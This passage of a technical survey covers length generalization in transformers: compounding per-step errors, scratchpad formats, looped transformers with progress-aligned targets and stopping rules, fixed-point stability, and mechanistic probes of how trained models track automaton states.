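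The best small models trained to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits had a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models with the same scratchpad but other position encodings failed on 13 numbers of 13 digits. The method also worked for multiplication, though less well: models trained on numbers of up to ten digits reached at least 78.55% accuracy when one number had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15.

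Whoever designs the numbering has to know in advance which tokens belong together. Cho and colleagues say that they rely heavily on intuition to design it and that their method only applies to tasks with a clear structure.

### How small errors add up

Even a model with a good lookup makes occasional mistakes. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and the model never recovers from an error, then

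P(all n steps are right) = (1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 30-step chain succeeds 97% of the time, but a 500-step chain succeeds only 61% of the time. For the 500-step chain to succeed 97% of the time, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.006%. Each of Cho and colleagues' longest sums requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so getting 90% of those sums right means making about one error per 10,000 tokens.

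This formula predicts a gradual decline. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, going from 20 steps to 40 lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. A model whose accuracy falls to chance soon after its training length must have a different problem, such as a lookup that stops working.

Assuming that a model never recovers from an error can also underestimate its final accuracy. In parity, one wrong flip makes every later state wrong until a second wrong flip corrects it. If each step has an independent error probability ε, the final answer after n steps is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^n) / 2. For 500 steps with a 0.1% error rate, this is 68%, while the probability that every step is correct is only 61%. In between 7% and 8% of runs, the model reaches the right answer through wrong states.

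Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that accuracy at turn 100 dropped when a model's history was edited to contain more mistakes. Larger models did not solve the problem, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected. For affected models, an error rate measured on short, mostly correct runs will underestimate the error rate on long ones.

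### Broad problems and deep problems

If long chains cause trouble, writing out the steps might sometimes do more harm than good. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found this in *Boule or Baguette?* for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". They built a dataset of over 23 million statements with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and fine-tuned pretrained models to say whether a statement is true, either directly or after writing a proof. The training data contained proofs up to the median length, and the test required longer ones.

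The title refers to the shapes of problem families. A boule, which is a round loaf, stands for a family with many different statements but fairly short proofs, and a baguette, which is long and thin, stands for a family of similar statements with long proofs. Written proofs generally helped on the broad, shallow families and hurt on the narrow or deep ones. The biggest loss was on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. On these, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly.

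The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgments, but on deep problems they often kept writing and never reached an answer. Models that answer directly avoid this risk, and in a narrow family of statements they may only need to detect a feature the statements share. The test scored only the true-or-false answer, and Tong and colleagues found that correct answers sometimes followed invalid proofs.

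To study this in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues arranged symbols in separate chains and trained one-layer models to say whether one symbol leads to another. One model answered directly, and the other first listed a whole chain. With more chains, the direct model got worse at generalizing to symbols further apart, while the model that wrote out steps stayed accurate. With longer chains, the direct model had the advantage. When the chains doubled in length, it needed vectors twice as wide, while the other model needed vectors four times as wide. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the useful signal getting diluted in a long text, which resembles the attention problem in Huang, Wen and colleagues' analysis. They don't claim that this dilution explains the results on logic.

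Their models learned from fixed formal proofs. Models that learn their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

### Updating the state while reading

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) removes the lookup in another way. The model reads the input a few tokens at a time. After each chunk, a small extra layer writes a short thought, such as "heads". A second small layer turns the thought into vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. The thoughts aren't added to the text, so the context doesn't grow, and the next symbol is always in the chunk the model is reading.

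Because the training data contain the correct thought for every chunk, the model can train on all the chunks in parallel. When it is used, it still has to process them in order.

They compared this with direct answers and ordinary chains of thought, using a pretrained Qwen model with 500 million parameters. One task was parity, told as a coin story like Anil and colleagues' but with only two people. In the other, the model tracked several variables with updates such as b = b + a. All the models were perfect at the training lengths. The tests ranged from the longest training length up to 100 updates:

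| Task | Longest training example | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Thinking states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 10 updates | 55% | 12% | 98% |
| Coin | 20 updates | 58% | 38% | 99% |
| Coin | 40 updates | 60% | 64% | 100% |
| Variables | 10 updates | 2% | 7% | 34% |
| Variables | 20 updates | 2% | 35% | 87% |
| Variables | 40 updates | 2% | 88% | 98% |

A coin has only two sides, so 12% is far worse than guessing. The model probably failed to produce a valid answer in most cases, much like the proof writers that never finished. The coin story also has little in it that helps with lookup, because its two repeating names don't identify a particular flip, just as the ten repeating colors didn't identify a particular bit.

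The thoughts can still be read, which is harder with most methods that reason internally. (*PAR* (2026) has a similar feature for looped models, in which each iteration can be decoded into an intermediate answer.)

Updating while reading only works well if the model has enough information to determine what to track. On math word problems, thinking states scored 42% and chain of thought 61%. In many of these problems, the question comes last, and by then the model may have calculated the wrong quantity. When Amos and colleagues put the question at the start of the problems the model had gotten wrong, overall accuracy rose from 42% to 49% without further training.

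### Why similar experiments disagree

Some models with written steps handle parity far beyond their training lengths and others fail almost at once. The following results all come from formats in which the states follow the whole input:

| Study | Help with lookup | Position encoding | Starting weights | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) | none | penalty for distance | pretrained | fails after 20 bits |
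| Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) | random labels | penalty for distance | pretrained | perfect to 60 bits |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) | random labels | penalty for distance | random | fails |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) | none | as in GPT-2 | random | chance at twice the training length |
| Cho and colleagues | none | no encoding | random | works to about 35 bits |
| Cho and colleagues | shared position numbers | coupled | random | nearly perfect to 100 bits |

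The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against a general rule than it looks, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and at twice the training length many of those vectors are untrained. The low sharing factor is better evidence because it doesn't involve new positions.

Position encoding may also explain conflicting results on the interleaved format. Liu and colleagues found that the format didn't help unless they added a penalty for distance, while the 2024 study got perfect results from the format alone. But BLOOMZ, the main model in that study, has such a penalty built in. Two other models without one gave similar results, so they may have learned to favor nearby tokens during pretraining.

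The role of pretraining is less clear for labels. In the 2024 study, random labels did not help a model that started from random weights, yet Huang, Wen and colleagues' models also started from random weights and learned to look things up by name. One likely reason is that their setup packs each update into a single vector, so a model that finds the name also gets the update. In the labelled parity format, the model has to find the word and then read the bit next to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that reading the neighboring token is the step that depends on pretraining. BLOOMZ's distance penalty may also have made it harder to learn to look far back.

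Studies that use the same updates can define the state differently. With five cups, the state can be the position of one ball or the arrangement of all five cups. Writing the full arrangement requires a table of 14,400 entries instead of 600, but exactly one update leads from any arrangement to any other, so Huang, Wen and colleagues' stronger guarantee applies. They tested that guarantee only on addition modulo 6, so it is not yet known whether writing more of the state would help a trained model track rearrangements.

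## Looped transformers and matching the number of loops to the length

A looped transformer takes more steps by repeating the update h ← B(h + e), in which the shared block B receives the input e again on every loop. Most work on length generalization in looped models deals with one of two problems: choosing how many loops to run, or keeping the vectors h usable after hundreds of passes through the same weights.

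### A short program, repeated n times

Fan and colleagues looked at tasks with no known RASP-L program, including parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. RASP-L doesn't allow loops, but a short program can carry out one step of each task, and repeating that step solves it. Fan and colleagues call a task n-RASP-L if a program of this form solves it:

prepare → one step, repeated T(n) times → finish

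All three parts are RASP-L programs, and the number of repetitions T(n) depends only on the length n. T(n) is n for parity and copying, and n + 1 for adding two n-digit binary numbers.

The parity program, which shifts the bits into an answer slot one by one, runs like this on 1 0 1 1 (the slot is in brackets):

```
          shifted bits      result in the slot
start     1 0 1 1 [ ]       0
loop 1    0 1 0 1 [1]       0 ⊕ 1 = 1    odd
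loop 2    0 0 1 0 [1]       1 ⊕ 1 = 0    even
loop 3    0 0 0 1 [0]       0 ⊕ 0 = 0    even
loop 4    0 0 0 0 [1]       0 ⊕ 1 = 1    odd
```

After the fourth loop, only zeros arrive, so the result would stay "odd" however long the program kept running.

Copying is simpler, since n shifts move the whole string into the answer slots. In addition, each loop adds all the columns without carrying, then moves every carry one place to the left. For 1 + 3 in binary, this gives:

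```
start      01 + 11      1 + 3
loop 1     10 + 10      2 + 2
loop 2     00 + 100     0 + 4
loop 3    100 + 000     4 + 0
```

The total never changes, and the loop ends when there is nothing left to carry. This is a correct general method, but unlike the two-state automaton, it doesn't compute the carries one at a time from the right.

### Training on final answers

Fan and colleagues train the model without targets for the individual steps, but the mix of input lengths constrains them. The model produces its whole answer at once, after as many loops as the input's length requires. The same weights must give the right answer for a 12-bit string after 12 loops and for an 11-bit string after 11, which encourages the block to do one step of the computation per loop.

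The models were small GPT-2-style transformers without position encodings, trained on lengths up to about 20. The looped model for parity, whose block had a single layer, was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. On copying and binary addition, the looped models were still almost perfect on inputs 10 symbols longer than in training, by which point ordinary transformers had failed. The ordinary transformers were 20 times as deep as the looped block, so they had about as much depth as the looped models used in training.

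Two other baselines did better than the ordinary transformer on some tasks but worse than the looped model. One wrote 20 filler tokens before its answer, which adds computation but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The other looped a fixed 20 times for each token it wrote. It did better than the ordinary transformer on copying and addition, so sharing weights helps to some extent even if the number of loops doesn't vary with the length. The looped models generally did worse without the repeated addition of e, most visibly on the addition task.

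These results used the correct number of loops for each test length. Fan and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't need it. The model runs up to some maximum number of loops, and the rule picks the loop at which the model is most confident in its own output:

T = the t that minimizes loss(output at loop t, the answer the model would give at loop t)

When the researchers averaged this loss over a whole test set of equal-length inputs, they could use it to pick a loop with nearly perfect accuracy. For single inputs, this method worked almost as well on addition and copying but less well on parity.

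The difference arises because the addition and copying models kept the right answer for a number of loops after finishing the task, although nobody had trained them to. The parity model did not, so stopping it a little late gives a wrong answer. The handwritten parity program would have kept its answer, so the trained model must differ from it in at least this respect.

### Addition with a fixed number of loops

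McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, got further on addition without matching the number of loops to the length. They write numbers with the lowest digit first and label each digit with its place in its number, so digits that belong in the same column share a position number. During training, the numbering starts at a random point between 1 and 100, so training on short sums also covers the position numbers that longer sums need. This method is close to the position coupling that Cho and colleagues used with scratchpads.

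After training on sums of up to 20 digits, standard transformers with this numbering correctly solved 92.9% of longer sums with up to 100 digits. Adding the input again at each layer and looping raised accuracy to 99.1%. The best model ran a block of eight layers twice and made half as many errors as a model with 16 separate layers that also re-added the input.

Two loops are too few to follow a carry through 100 columns one column at a time, but the model gets a new pass for every column because it writes its answer digit by digit, starting from the lowest. The digit it has just written reveals the carry. If the previous column held 4 and 5, for example, a written 9 means no carry and a written 0 means a carry of 1. The number of steps therefore grows with length because the model writes more digits, and looping only improves the work within each step.

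McLeish and colleagues got mixed results on sorting when they tested on both longer lists and longer numbers. The looped model found the smallest number 68.5% of the time, against 49.7% for a standard transformer, but it sorted the whole list correctly only 2.6% of the time, against 4.5% for the standard one.

### Telling each loop what to compute

Running more loops on a longer input does not help if the model has never learned to do one step per loop. *PAR*, published in October 2026, shows this on the S5 task. The prompt lists moves that rearrange the items in five boxes and asks what is in one of the boxes, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The training examples had up to 16 moves. A looped model trained with varying numbers of loops scored 55% at 32 moves and 20% at 64, even with the best number of loops for each length. A model with 48 separate layers scored 39% and 14%.

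Training on the final answer leaves open how far each loop should advance. The method in *PAR*, called Progress-Aligned Recurrence, settles this with a target for every loop. If z_k is the correct state after k moves and the problem has d moves, then

target at loop k = z_k, for k = 1, ..., d

For parity on 1 0 1 1, the targets would be odd, odd, even and odd. The model has to work from left to right, whereas Fan and colleagues' training lets it work in any order.

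The second part of the method keeps the size of the vectors constant. After each loop, the model rescales every token's vector:

h_k ← h_k × size(h_1) / size(h_k)

Here, size means the root mean square of the vector's entries. If each loop made vectors 1% larger, 512 loops would make them about 160 times as large, and the block would receive inputs unlike those in its training.

The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. The first eight layers process the prompt once, the middle eight form the loop, and the last eight turn the result into an answer. The loop receives no counter, so its vectors must encode both the current arrangement and the place in the list of moves.

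The main test is swap-S5, in which each move swaps two items or does nothing. Training used up to 32 moves. An answer counts as correct only if all five boxes are right, which a random guess achieves about 0.8% of the time.

| Moves in the test | PAR | RLT | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% |
| 512 | 95.5% | 55.7% | 0.8% |

The chain-of-thought model started from the same pretrained model, used the same data and number of training steps, and wrote out the full state as it went. Its accuracy was 100% at 32 moves, 35.6% at 64 and 3.1% at 128. The model writes its trace after the complete list of moves, so it has to look back and find each move. In the parity experiments, formats like this did much better once the model had labels or shared position numbers to guide it. The 0.8% is therefore a result for one plain format and is weak evidence about written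 steps in general.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly earlier model, RLT, whose recurrence runs from one token to the next. Some layers read the input in parallel, and the rest process the tokens in order, each time receiving their own final output from the previous token. The number of steps therefore grows with the length of the input, and the model needs no stopping rule. After training on inputs of at most 40 bits, two versions of RLT got 100% on 256-bit parity in every run, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer was at chance.

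Zhang and colleagues also tried passing the state on only once every four tokens, which is faster. Accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99%, but on swap-S5 with 64 moves it fell from 100% to 20%. A single pass can probably count four bits easily but has trouble combining four swaps in the right order.

The RLT models were trained from scratch and had fewer than 30 million parameters, while the pretrained Qwen model had about 500 million. *PAR*'s lead over RLT could come partly from this larger, pretrained model. *PAR* also took RLT's scores from the earlier paper instead of retraining the RLT models.

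### Which parts matter

The ablations in *PAR* are better evidence for the method because they change one thing at a time on the same model. They use S5, with training sequences of up to 16 moves. The reach in this table is the length at which accuracy falls halfway to chance, divided by the longest training length. The tests stopped at 256 moves, so the highest possible reach is 16.

| Target | Vector size held constant | Reach | Accuracy at 256 moves, by run |
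|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every loop | yes | about 2 | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer at the last loop | no | 1.5 | 15% |
| Final answer at the last loop | yes | below 1 to 8 | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves at loop k | no | 1.8 | 20% |
| State after k moves at loop k | yes | 16 | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Neither part works alone. Requiring the final answer at every loop seems particularly unhelpful, since the first loop can't compute the result of 16 moves without a shortcut.

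The second row follows Fan and colleagues' recipe, which did much better in their own experiments. The two results don't contradict each other, because the task here is harder and the model is pretrained and has position encodings. Together they suggest that giving the model the right number of loops is not enough for some tasks.

The weights a model starts from also matter. In a test on A5, the researchers first trained the model to solve up to 16 moves in a single pass, then switched to progress-aligned training. Its reach was about 1.4, compared with 16 for models that started from the original pretrained weights. The model kept its one-pass solution and never learned to take one step per loop.

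Results also vary a lot between runs. The 95.5% on swap-S5 is an average over six runs with a standard deviation of 11 points. In another set of six, which also learned when to stop, five scored above 99% at 512 moves and one scored 59.9%. Larger models were less reliable. On S5 with 256 moves, the average over three runs was 71.7% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 57.8% for 3 billion and 80.7% for 7 billion, although the best run at each size scored 100%. Models from the newer Qwen3 family averaged at most 53%.

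An average of 70% here usually means that some runs learned a rule that extrapolates and others didn't. Both kinds can look the same at the training lengths, so anyone using the method would have to test each trained model on longer inputs.

The method also needs a task with a natural sequence of steps. In one benchmark, the model must decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. A good way to do this is to expand outward from the starting point in all directions at once, so there is no single "state after k steps" to use as a target. No version of the training reached even 3.5 times the training length on this task. On a chain of table lookups, which has a fixed order, a variant trained on up to 8 lookups was 94% accurate at 64.

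### Learning without step labels

A program that generates training data can also supply the correct intermediate states, but most real data doesn't include them. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so *PAR* has a copy of the model solve the shorter problem and uses its answer as the target for loop k on the full one. The only labels are final answers. Lee and colleagues' models used their own answers to move on to longer problems, whereas *PAR* uses the answers to fill in the steps of problems whose final answers are known.

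On S5, this version scored 85% at 256 moves, compared with 99 to 100% for training with step labels. Its performance also depends on how the copy is set up. Of five arrangements, three reached about 16 times the training length, and the other two only 2.6 and 5.6 times.

On swap-S5, the first models without step labels scored between 0% and 5.5% at 512 moves. The researchers suspected the position encoding because accuracy fell suddenly rather than gradually. They trained the models a little longer while multiplying the position numbers by a random factor of up to 8, as if the moves were spread over a longer text. This raised accuracy at 512 moves to between 26.7% and 99.7%, depending on the model. A run that used stretched positions from the start scored 100%.

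The same stretching did not help models that had not learned to take one step per loop. Familiar position numbers apparently let a model keep using its step rule further along the input, but only if it has already learned that rule.

### Knowing when to stop

Models trained with one target per loop give the correct answer when the number of loops equals the number of moves, d, but at 512 moves their accuracy drops to nearly zero within a few more loops. *PAR* therefore also trains the existing output layer to predict whether the computation has finished. The correct prediction is "no" for every loop before d and "yes" at loop d.

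Stopping at the first "yes" works poorly, because a single false "yes" in 512 loops ends the run early. The rule that worked best picks the first loop that gives "yes" a probability above one half and starts a stretch of eight loops in which at least six do the same. It returns that loop's answer and discards the later ones, which may already have decayed.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy at 512 moves |
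|---|---|
| Correct number of loops given | 93.2% |
| First "yes" | 77.8% |
| Eight "yes" in a row | 90.3% |
| Six "yes" out of eight | 92.9% |

The model can therefore work out the length for itself with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried training it to hold its answer after finishing, so that stopping late would do no harm, but accuracy at 16 times the training length fell below 1%. They attribute this to the same block having to advance the state on some loops and leave it unchanged on others. A version that combined holding with stretched positions averaged 76.9%, with a standard deviation of 38 points.

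### Loops that settle

A loop can avoid the stopping problem altogether if it reaches a fixed point, meaning a set of vectors that another loop leaves unchanged:

h* = B(h* + e)

Running parity shows how this can work. The task is to give the parity after every bit, not only after the last. Suppose that every position's result starts at 0, with 1 standing for odd, and that on each loop every position combines its left neighbour's current result with its own bit.

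```
input     1 0 1 1
loop 1    1 0 1 1
loop 2    1 1 1 0
loop 3    1 1 0 0
loop 4    1 1 0 1
loop 5    1 1 0 1
```

After k loops, the first k results are correct and stay fixed. A longer string needs more loops before all its results are correct, but extra loops after that don't change them.

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) trained a looped layer on this task with 32 bits and up to 30 loops, then tested it with 512 bits and 500 loops. The best design got all 512 outputs right on 99.9% of strings, averaged over ten runs. Designs that did not add the input again on each loop scored 0% at 512 bits in every configuration, although one had averaged 95% at 32 bits.

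A loop that updates a single number instead of vectors shows why the input has to be added at every step. Suppose the update is h ← 0.5h + e, where e is the input. From any starting value, h converges to 2 if e is 1 and to 6 if e is 3. If the input is used only as the starting value and the update is h ← 0.5h, h converges to 0 for every input, so the result no longer depends on the input.

Real networks can have several fixed points, so the input might still determine which one they reach. Labovich proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, a network that doesn't receive the input on each loop has isolated fixed points that don't move with the input, so the input can only select among them. If the network does receive the input on each loop, its fixed points can shift smoothly as the input changes. Isolated fixed points are especially useless for longer strings, because the ones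 a model learned for 32 positions mostly don't carry over to 512.

If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.5, h would grow forever. In a network, the corresponding quantity is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how a small change in h affects the next h. If the spectral radius is below 1 near a fixed point, small disturbances there die out. Labovich finds that normalizing the vectors after each loop helps keep it below 1. In one model trained on sudoku, the spectral radius was 0.96 with this normalization and 5.59 at the same point when he removed it.

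Labovich presents these conditions as necessary and leaves open what would be sufficient. The design that averaged 99.9% on running parity averaged only 28.9% when the learning rate was ten times higher, with some runs working and others failing. The attention window was also only five tokens wide, because the usual position encoding had caused failures at new lengths, and a window that narrow encourages the model to pass results between neighbouring tokens.

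### Language models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on math word problems. Three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops) settled quickly. Each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so the vectors went around the same cycle on every pass. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, and it is the only one that doesn't add the input again on each loop.

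The models differ in many other ways, so Blayney and colleagues also tested the designs with random weights. None was stable without the repeated input. Adding it stabilized most of them, but Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers remained unstable.

A more controlled experiment compared small language models that differed only in the factor setting how strongly the old vectors carried over from one loop to the next. Training used 8 loops on average and at most 16. Models with a factor well below 1 predicted text equally well when they ran for more loops. With a factor of exactly 1, the vectors kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training range.

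Extra loops do no harm once a model has settled, but they don't necessarily help. According to Labovich, earlier work found that a large looped language model's performance levelled off beyond the number of loops used in training. If a model settles after a few loops whatever the input, further loops can't help it with a longer problem. In running parity, by contrast, the number of loops needed to settle grows with the length of the string.

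Researchers also disagree somewhat about normalization. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed the step that normalizes Ouro's vectors between loops. On a task with two possible answers, the model stopped giving either one, so accuracy fell to zero. But the vectors had grown or shrunk by no more than a factor of about two, so an extreme change in their size was not the cause.

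For each of two tasks, they then trained 32 small models from scratch, 16 with this normalization and 16 without it. The models without it were never worse and did better beyond the training depth. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the loop at test time has to match the loop in training, and that normalization itself isn't what makes extra loops usable.

In the *PAR* ablations, however, the models without rescaling also trained without it, so their loops were the same in training and testing, and they still failed. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Viakhirev and colleagues trained with four loops, on Boolean circuits and chains of pointers, while the *PAR* models ran up to 256 loops. A small drift may be harmless over a few dozen loops but cause failure over hundreds. *PAR* also restores each vector to its own earlier size, which differs from applying a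 learned normalization layer.

### Answers that decay

A wrong answer after too many loops can mean either that the model never computed the right one or that it computed it and then lost it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind RASP-L) separates these cases. Each prompt contains a random automaton's transition table followed by up to 32 input symbols, so the model has to look up the step rule instead of learning one fixed table. The model uses the same update as Fan and colleagues' model and runs one loop per symbol.

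Models trained only on the last state were 100% accurate on 32 symbols after 32 loops, but only 60.8% accurate after 33 loops and 22.3% after 64. The inputs were the same, so the extra loops turned correct answers into wrong ones.

A small change in training almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give the state after one randomly chosen symbol, instead of always the last. Accuracy after 64 loops rose to 99.8%, with the same number of targets per example. The model computes the state after symbol k at loop k. If the target is the tenth state and the model runs for 32 loops, it has to keep that state for 22 loops, and it apparently learns a way of keeping states that also works for longer. This method requires correct intermediate states, but only one per example.

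Varying the number of loops during training also helped, and needed only final answers. Models trained with always four extra loops were 30.0% accurate after 64 loops, while those trained with between zero and eight extra loops were 85.6% accurate.

Keeping an answer is a different skill from handling longer inputs. With 64 symbols and 96 loops, the models trained on random positions scored 82.7%. Models trained on final answers with a random number of loops scored 93.0%, although they were slightly worse at keeping answers at the original length.

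Freezing each position as soon as its state is correct, while the others continue, would save computation, but in two kinds of models that kept their answers well, it reduced final accuracy from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each position four loops later did not reduce accuracy. The output layer can evidently read a state before later positions can use it, so a stopping rule based only on correct or confident answers can stop too early.

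### How much each method is told

Looped models need no written steps, but the methods that extrapolate well still receive a good deal of information about the task.

| Method | Training targets | Number of loops | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | final answer | one per symbol in training; given or chosen by confidence in the test | short lengths first |
| McLeish and colleagues | answer, lowest digit first | fixed | which digits belong together |
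| PAR | state after every move | one per move in training; given or learned in the test | pretrained model |
| PAR without step labels | final answer | one per move | the start of a problem is itself a problem |
| Labovich, running parity | parity after every bit | random up to 30 in training; 500 in the test | attention limited to nearby tokens |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | last state, or one random state | one per symbol | step rule in the prompt |

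Although nobody tells Labovich's models how many loops a string requires, they get as many step labels as PAR does, because the correct output in running parity consists of all the intermediate states. The labels belong to positions in the string instead of loops.

Setting the number of loops equal to the length gives the model a strong hint about both the task's sequential structure and the size of each step. It also takes more loops than a tree of updates, which would need only about nine for 512 moves. Xu and Sato's looped models learned to work that fast, but at a length they had trained on. A model that has learned to take one step per loop can use the same step for the 500th move, while a tree has to combine longer and longer stretches of the input.

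Some compromise between the two is possible. In one run, a *PAR* model trained to advance two moves per loop was still 99% accurate at 512 moves, 32 times its training length, with 288 loops. But Liang and colleagues found that even looped models that extrapolate well stop doing so at extreme lengths.

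## What trained models compute between input and answer

A model that answers correctly at new lengths may have learned the step rule, or something else that gives the same answers on the test strings. Researchers try to tell these apart by examining the vectors the model computes between input and answer. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a vector from the middle of the computation, to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read a state from such vectors, and they can detect information that the output layer ignores. Both methods can show that a vector contains the state, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the state by copying a vector from one run into another and checking whether the second run continues from the first run's state.

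### A transition table spread over neurons

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RLT, looked for the automaton's table inside models that write out their steps in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. They used three groups of 60 elements: addition modulo 60, A5, and A4 × Z5, in which the order of the updates matters but a constant-depth shortcut exists. Each task has 60 states and 60 symbols, so its table has 3,600 entries, one for each pair of a symbol and a current state. Exactly 60 of these pairs lead to each next state.

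The model, which resembles GPT-2, reads all the symbols and then writes the states one by one. Patching on A5 showed that each step depends mainly on the feed-forward parts of the first layer and the last few layers. The first layer's feed-forward part prepares the current symbol, and attention moves it to the position of the last written state. The feed-forward parts of the last few layers then produce the next state at that position. The final layer alone accounts for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

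A feed-forward part consists of neurons, each of which responds to certain inputs by raising the scores of certain outputs. For parity, an ideal "odd" neuron would respond to a 1 in state even and to a 0 in state odd. Zhang and colleagues took the 60 pairs of state and input to which each neuron contributed most and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. In the last layer, 90.0% of the neurons matched a state, compared with 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it.

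This test is lenient. A neuron passes if 12 of its 60 pairs are right, where chance would give about one for any particular state. Only about 15.5% of the neurons in the last layer got all 60 right, so most of them are rough detectors that work together. Two scores measure how well they do this as a group. If N(p) is the set of neurons active on prompt p, then

overlap(p, p′) = |N(p) ∩ N(p′)| / |N(p) ∪ N(p′)|

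Compression is the overlap between two prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is 1 minus the overlap between two prompts that lead to different states. Both averaged close to 1 at every step in all three groups. So the model activates almost the same neurons for pairs that lead to the same state and almost entirely different neurons for pairs that lead to different states, much as a network that contained the table would.

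However, the scores compare prompts at the same step. Across steps, the active neurons included on average only about a quarter of those assigned to the correct state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses partly different neurons at different steps. It would not need to do so if it used a single table for all steps.

The model's answers on another test also support the step rule. Each training sequence drew its symbols from one part of the group, such as the permutations that move three objects in a cycle, while the test sequences mixed the parts. The model had perfect accuracy on the mixed sequences in all three groups. It had seen no such mixtures in training, so it could not have learned patterns specific to them. But the step rule needs only single pairs of symbol and state, and all of those occurred in training.

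### Skipped states, wrong states and longer inputs

Real reasoning often leaves out steps, so Zhang and colleagues also trained models on scratchpads with randomly missing states. At each position, probes could decode the next state and the two after it, and the later states appeared in later layers. When they suppressed the next state inside the network, probes could no longer decode the one after it either. The model seems to apply the step rule several times in successive layers, rather than learning a separate rule for two steps at once.

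Errors in older states hardly mattered as long as the latest state was correct, but when the latest state was wrong, the model wrote the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. This low score is evidence that the model applied the step rule. In these groups, one symbol never takes two different states to the same next state, so applying the rule to a wrong state always gives a wrong result.

Training on scratchpads that contained such errors raised the score to 89.6%. Probes and masking suggest that the last layer attended to the position where the model had computed the previous state, and used the internal vector there instead of the wrong token in the text. This makes the model more robust, but it also means the next state no longer depends fully on the written one.

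Changes to the training data fixed the model's failures in every condition except greater length. With training on sequences of up to 20 symbols, accuracy was 99% at 20, 87% at 22, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and zero at 30. An LSTM stayed perfect. Once the model had written more states than it ever did in training, the active neurons matched the correct state much less often. On slightly longer sequences, though, the match improved again in the last few steps, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that activating the right neurons may not be the decisive problem. Another plausible cause is that the model fails to look up the right symbol. In this format all the symbols come before the states, and some attention heads gather information about the whole input at the separator between them. The model then has to pick out the right symbol from that information.

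The model that gives the best evidence for a complete transition table still fails on sequences five symbols longer than its training length. A looped transformer in the same study did worse than the model that wrote out its steps. It stayed accurate on somewhat longer sequences than a single-pass transformer, but unlike the model that wrote out its steps, it did not learn the longer sequences even when training included them.

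### A state that stays put and a state that travels

Liang and colleagues examined looped models that do extrapolate. In their main task, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and has to name the entity reached by following the relations in order. Each relation is a permutation of the entities, so it never maps two entities to the same one. They trained the models on lists of up to 11 relations, with only the final answers as targets.

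They compared two designs. One follows Fan and colleagues, with one loop per input token and the input added again on every loop. The other receives the input once and runs a random number of loops in training, between two and eight. The designs also differ in normalization and in where the model gives its answer, so the number of loops need not be what causes the differences in what they learned. The sketch shows where the state is in each, with e1 for the first entity reached:

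```
                        r1    r2    r3    end marker
fixed position
    loop 1                                e1
    loop 2                                e2
    loop 3                                e3

travelling state
    early loops         e1
    later                     e2
    later still                     e3
```

In the first design, the logit lens always recovered the current entity at the end marker, even on inputs with 14 relations, and almost never at the relations themselves. On each loop, attention from the end marker moved to the next relation. The researchers then copied the end marker's vector from one prompt into another. If the model follows the step rule, it should apply the second prompt's next relation to the first prompt's entity. At step 14, three steps beyond training, it did so in 95.2% of cases and never gave the second prompt's own next entity. Because the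 entity and the relation came from different prompts, this is strong evidence that the model combines them with a step rule.

In the second design, each entity becomes readable at the position of the relation that leads to it, and the computation advances by one or two positions per loop. Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at position 5 with one from a prompt with the same relations but a different starting entity. After 14 relations, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 73.4% of cases and the original prompt's answer in 12.5%.

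The fixed position also appeared in models trained on arithmetic modulo 11 and on randomly generated automata, though with different attention heads. The researchers found the travelling state in two more models, both trained on the entity task.

### Readable but no longer usable

The fixed-position model has to identify the next relation without position numbers to count with. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's vector changes once the model has used it. When they gave relation 14 the vector it would normally have two loops after its turn, but left its input token unchanged, the model skipped it as if it had already been used and went on to relation 15.

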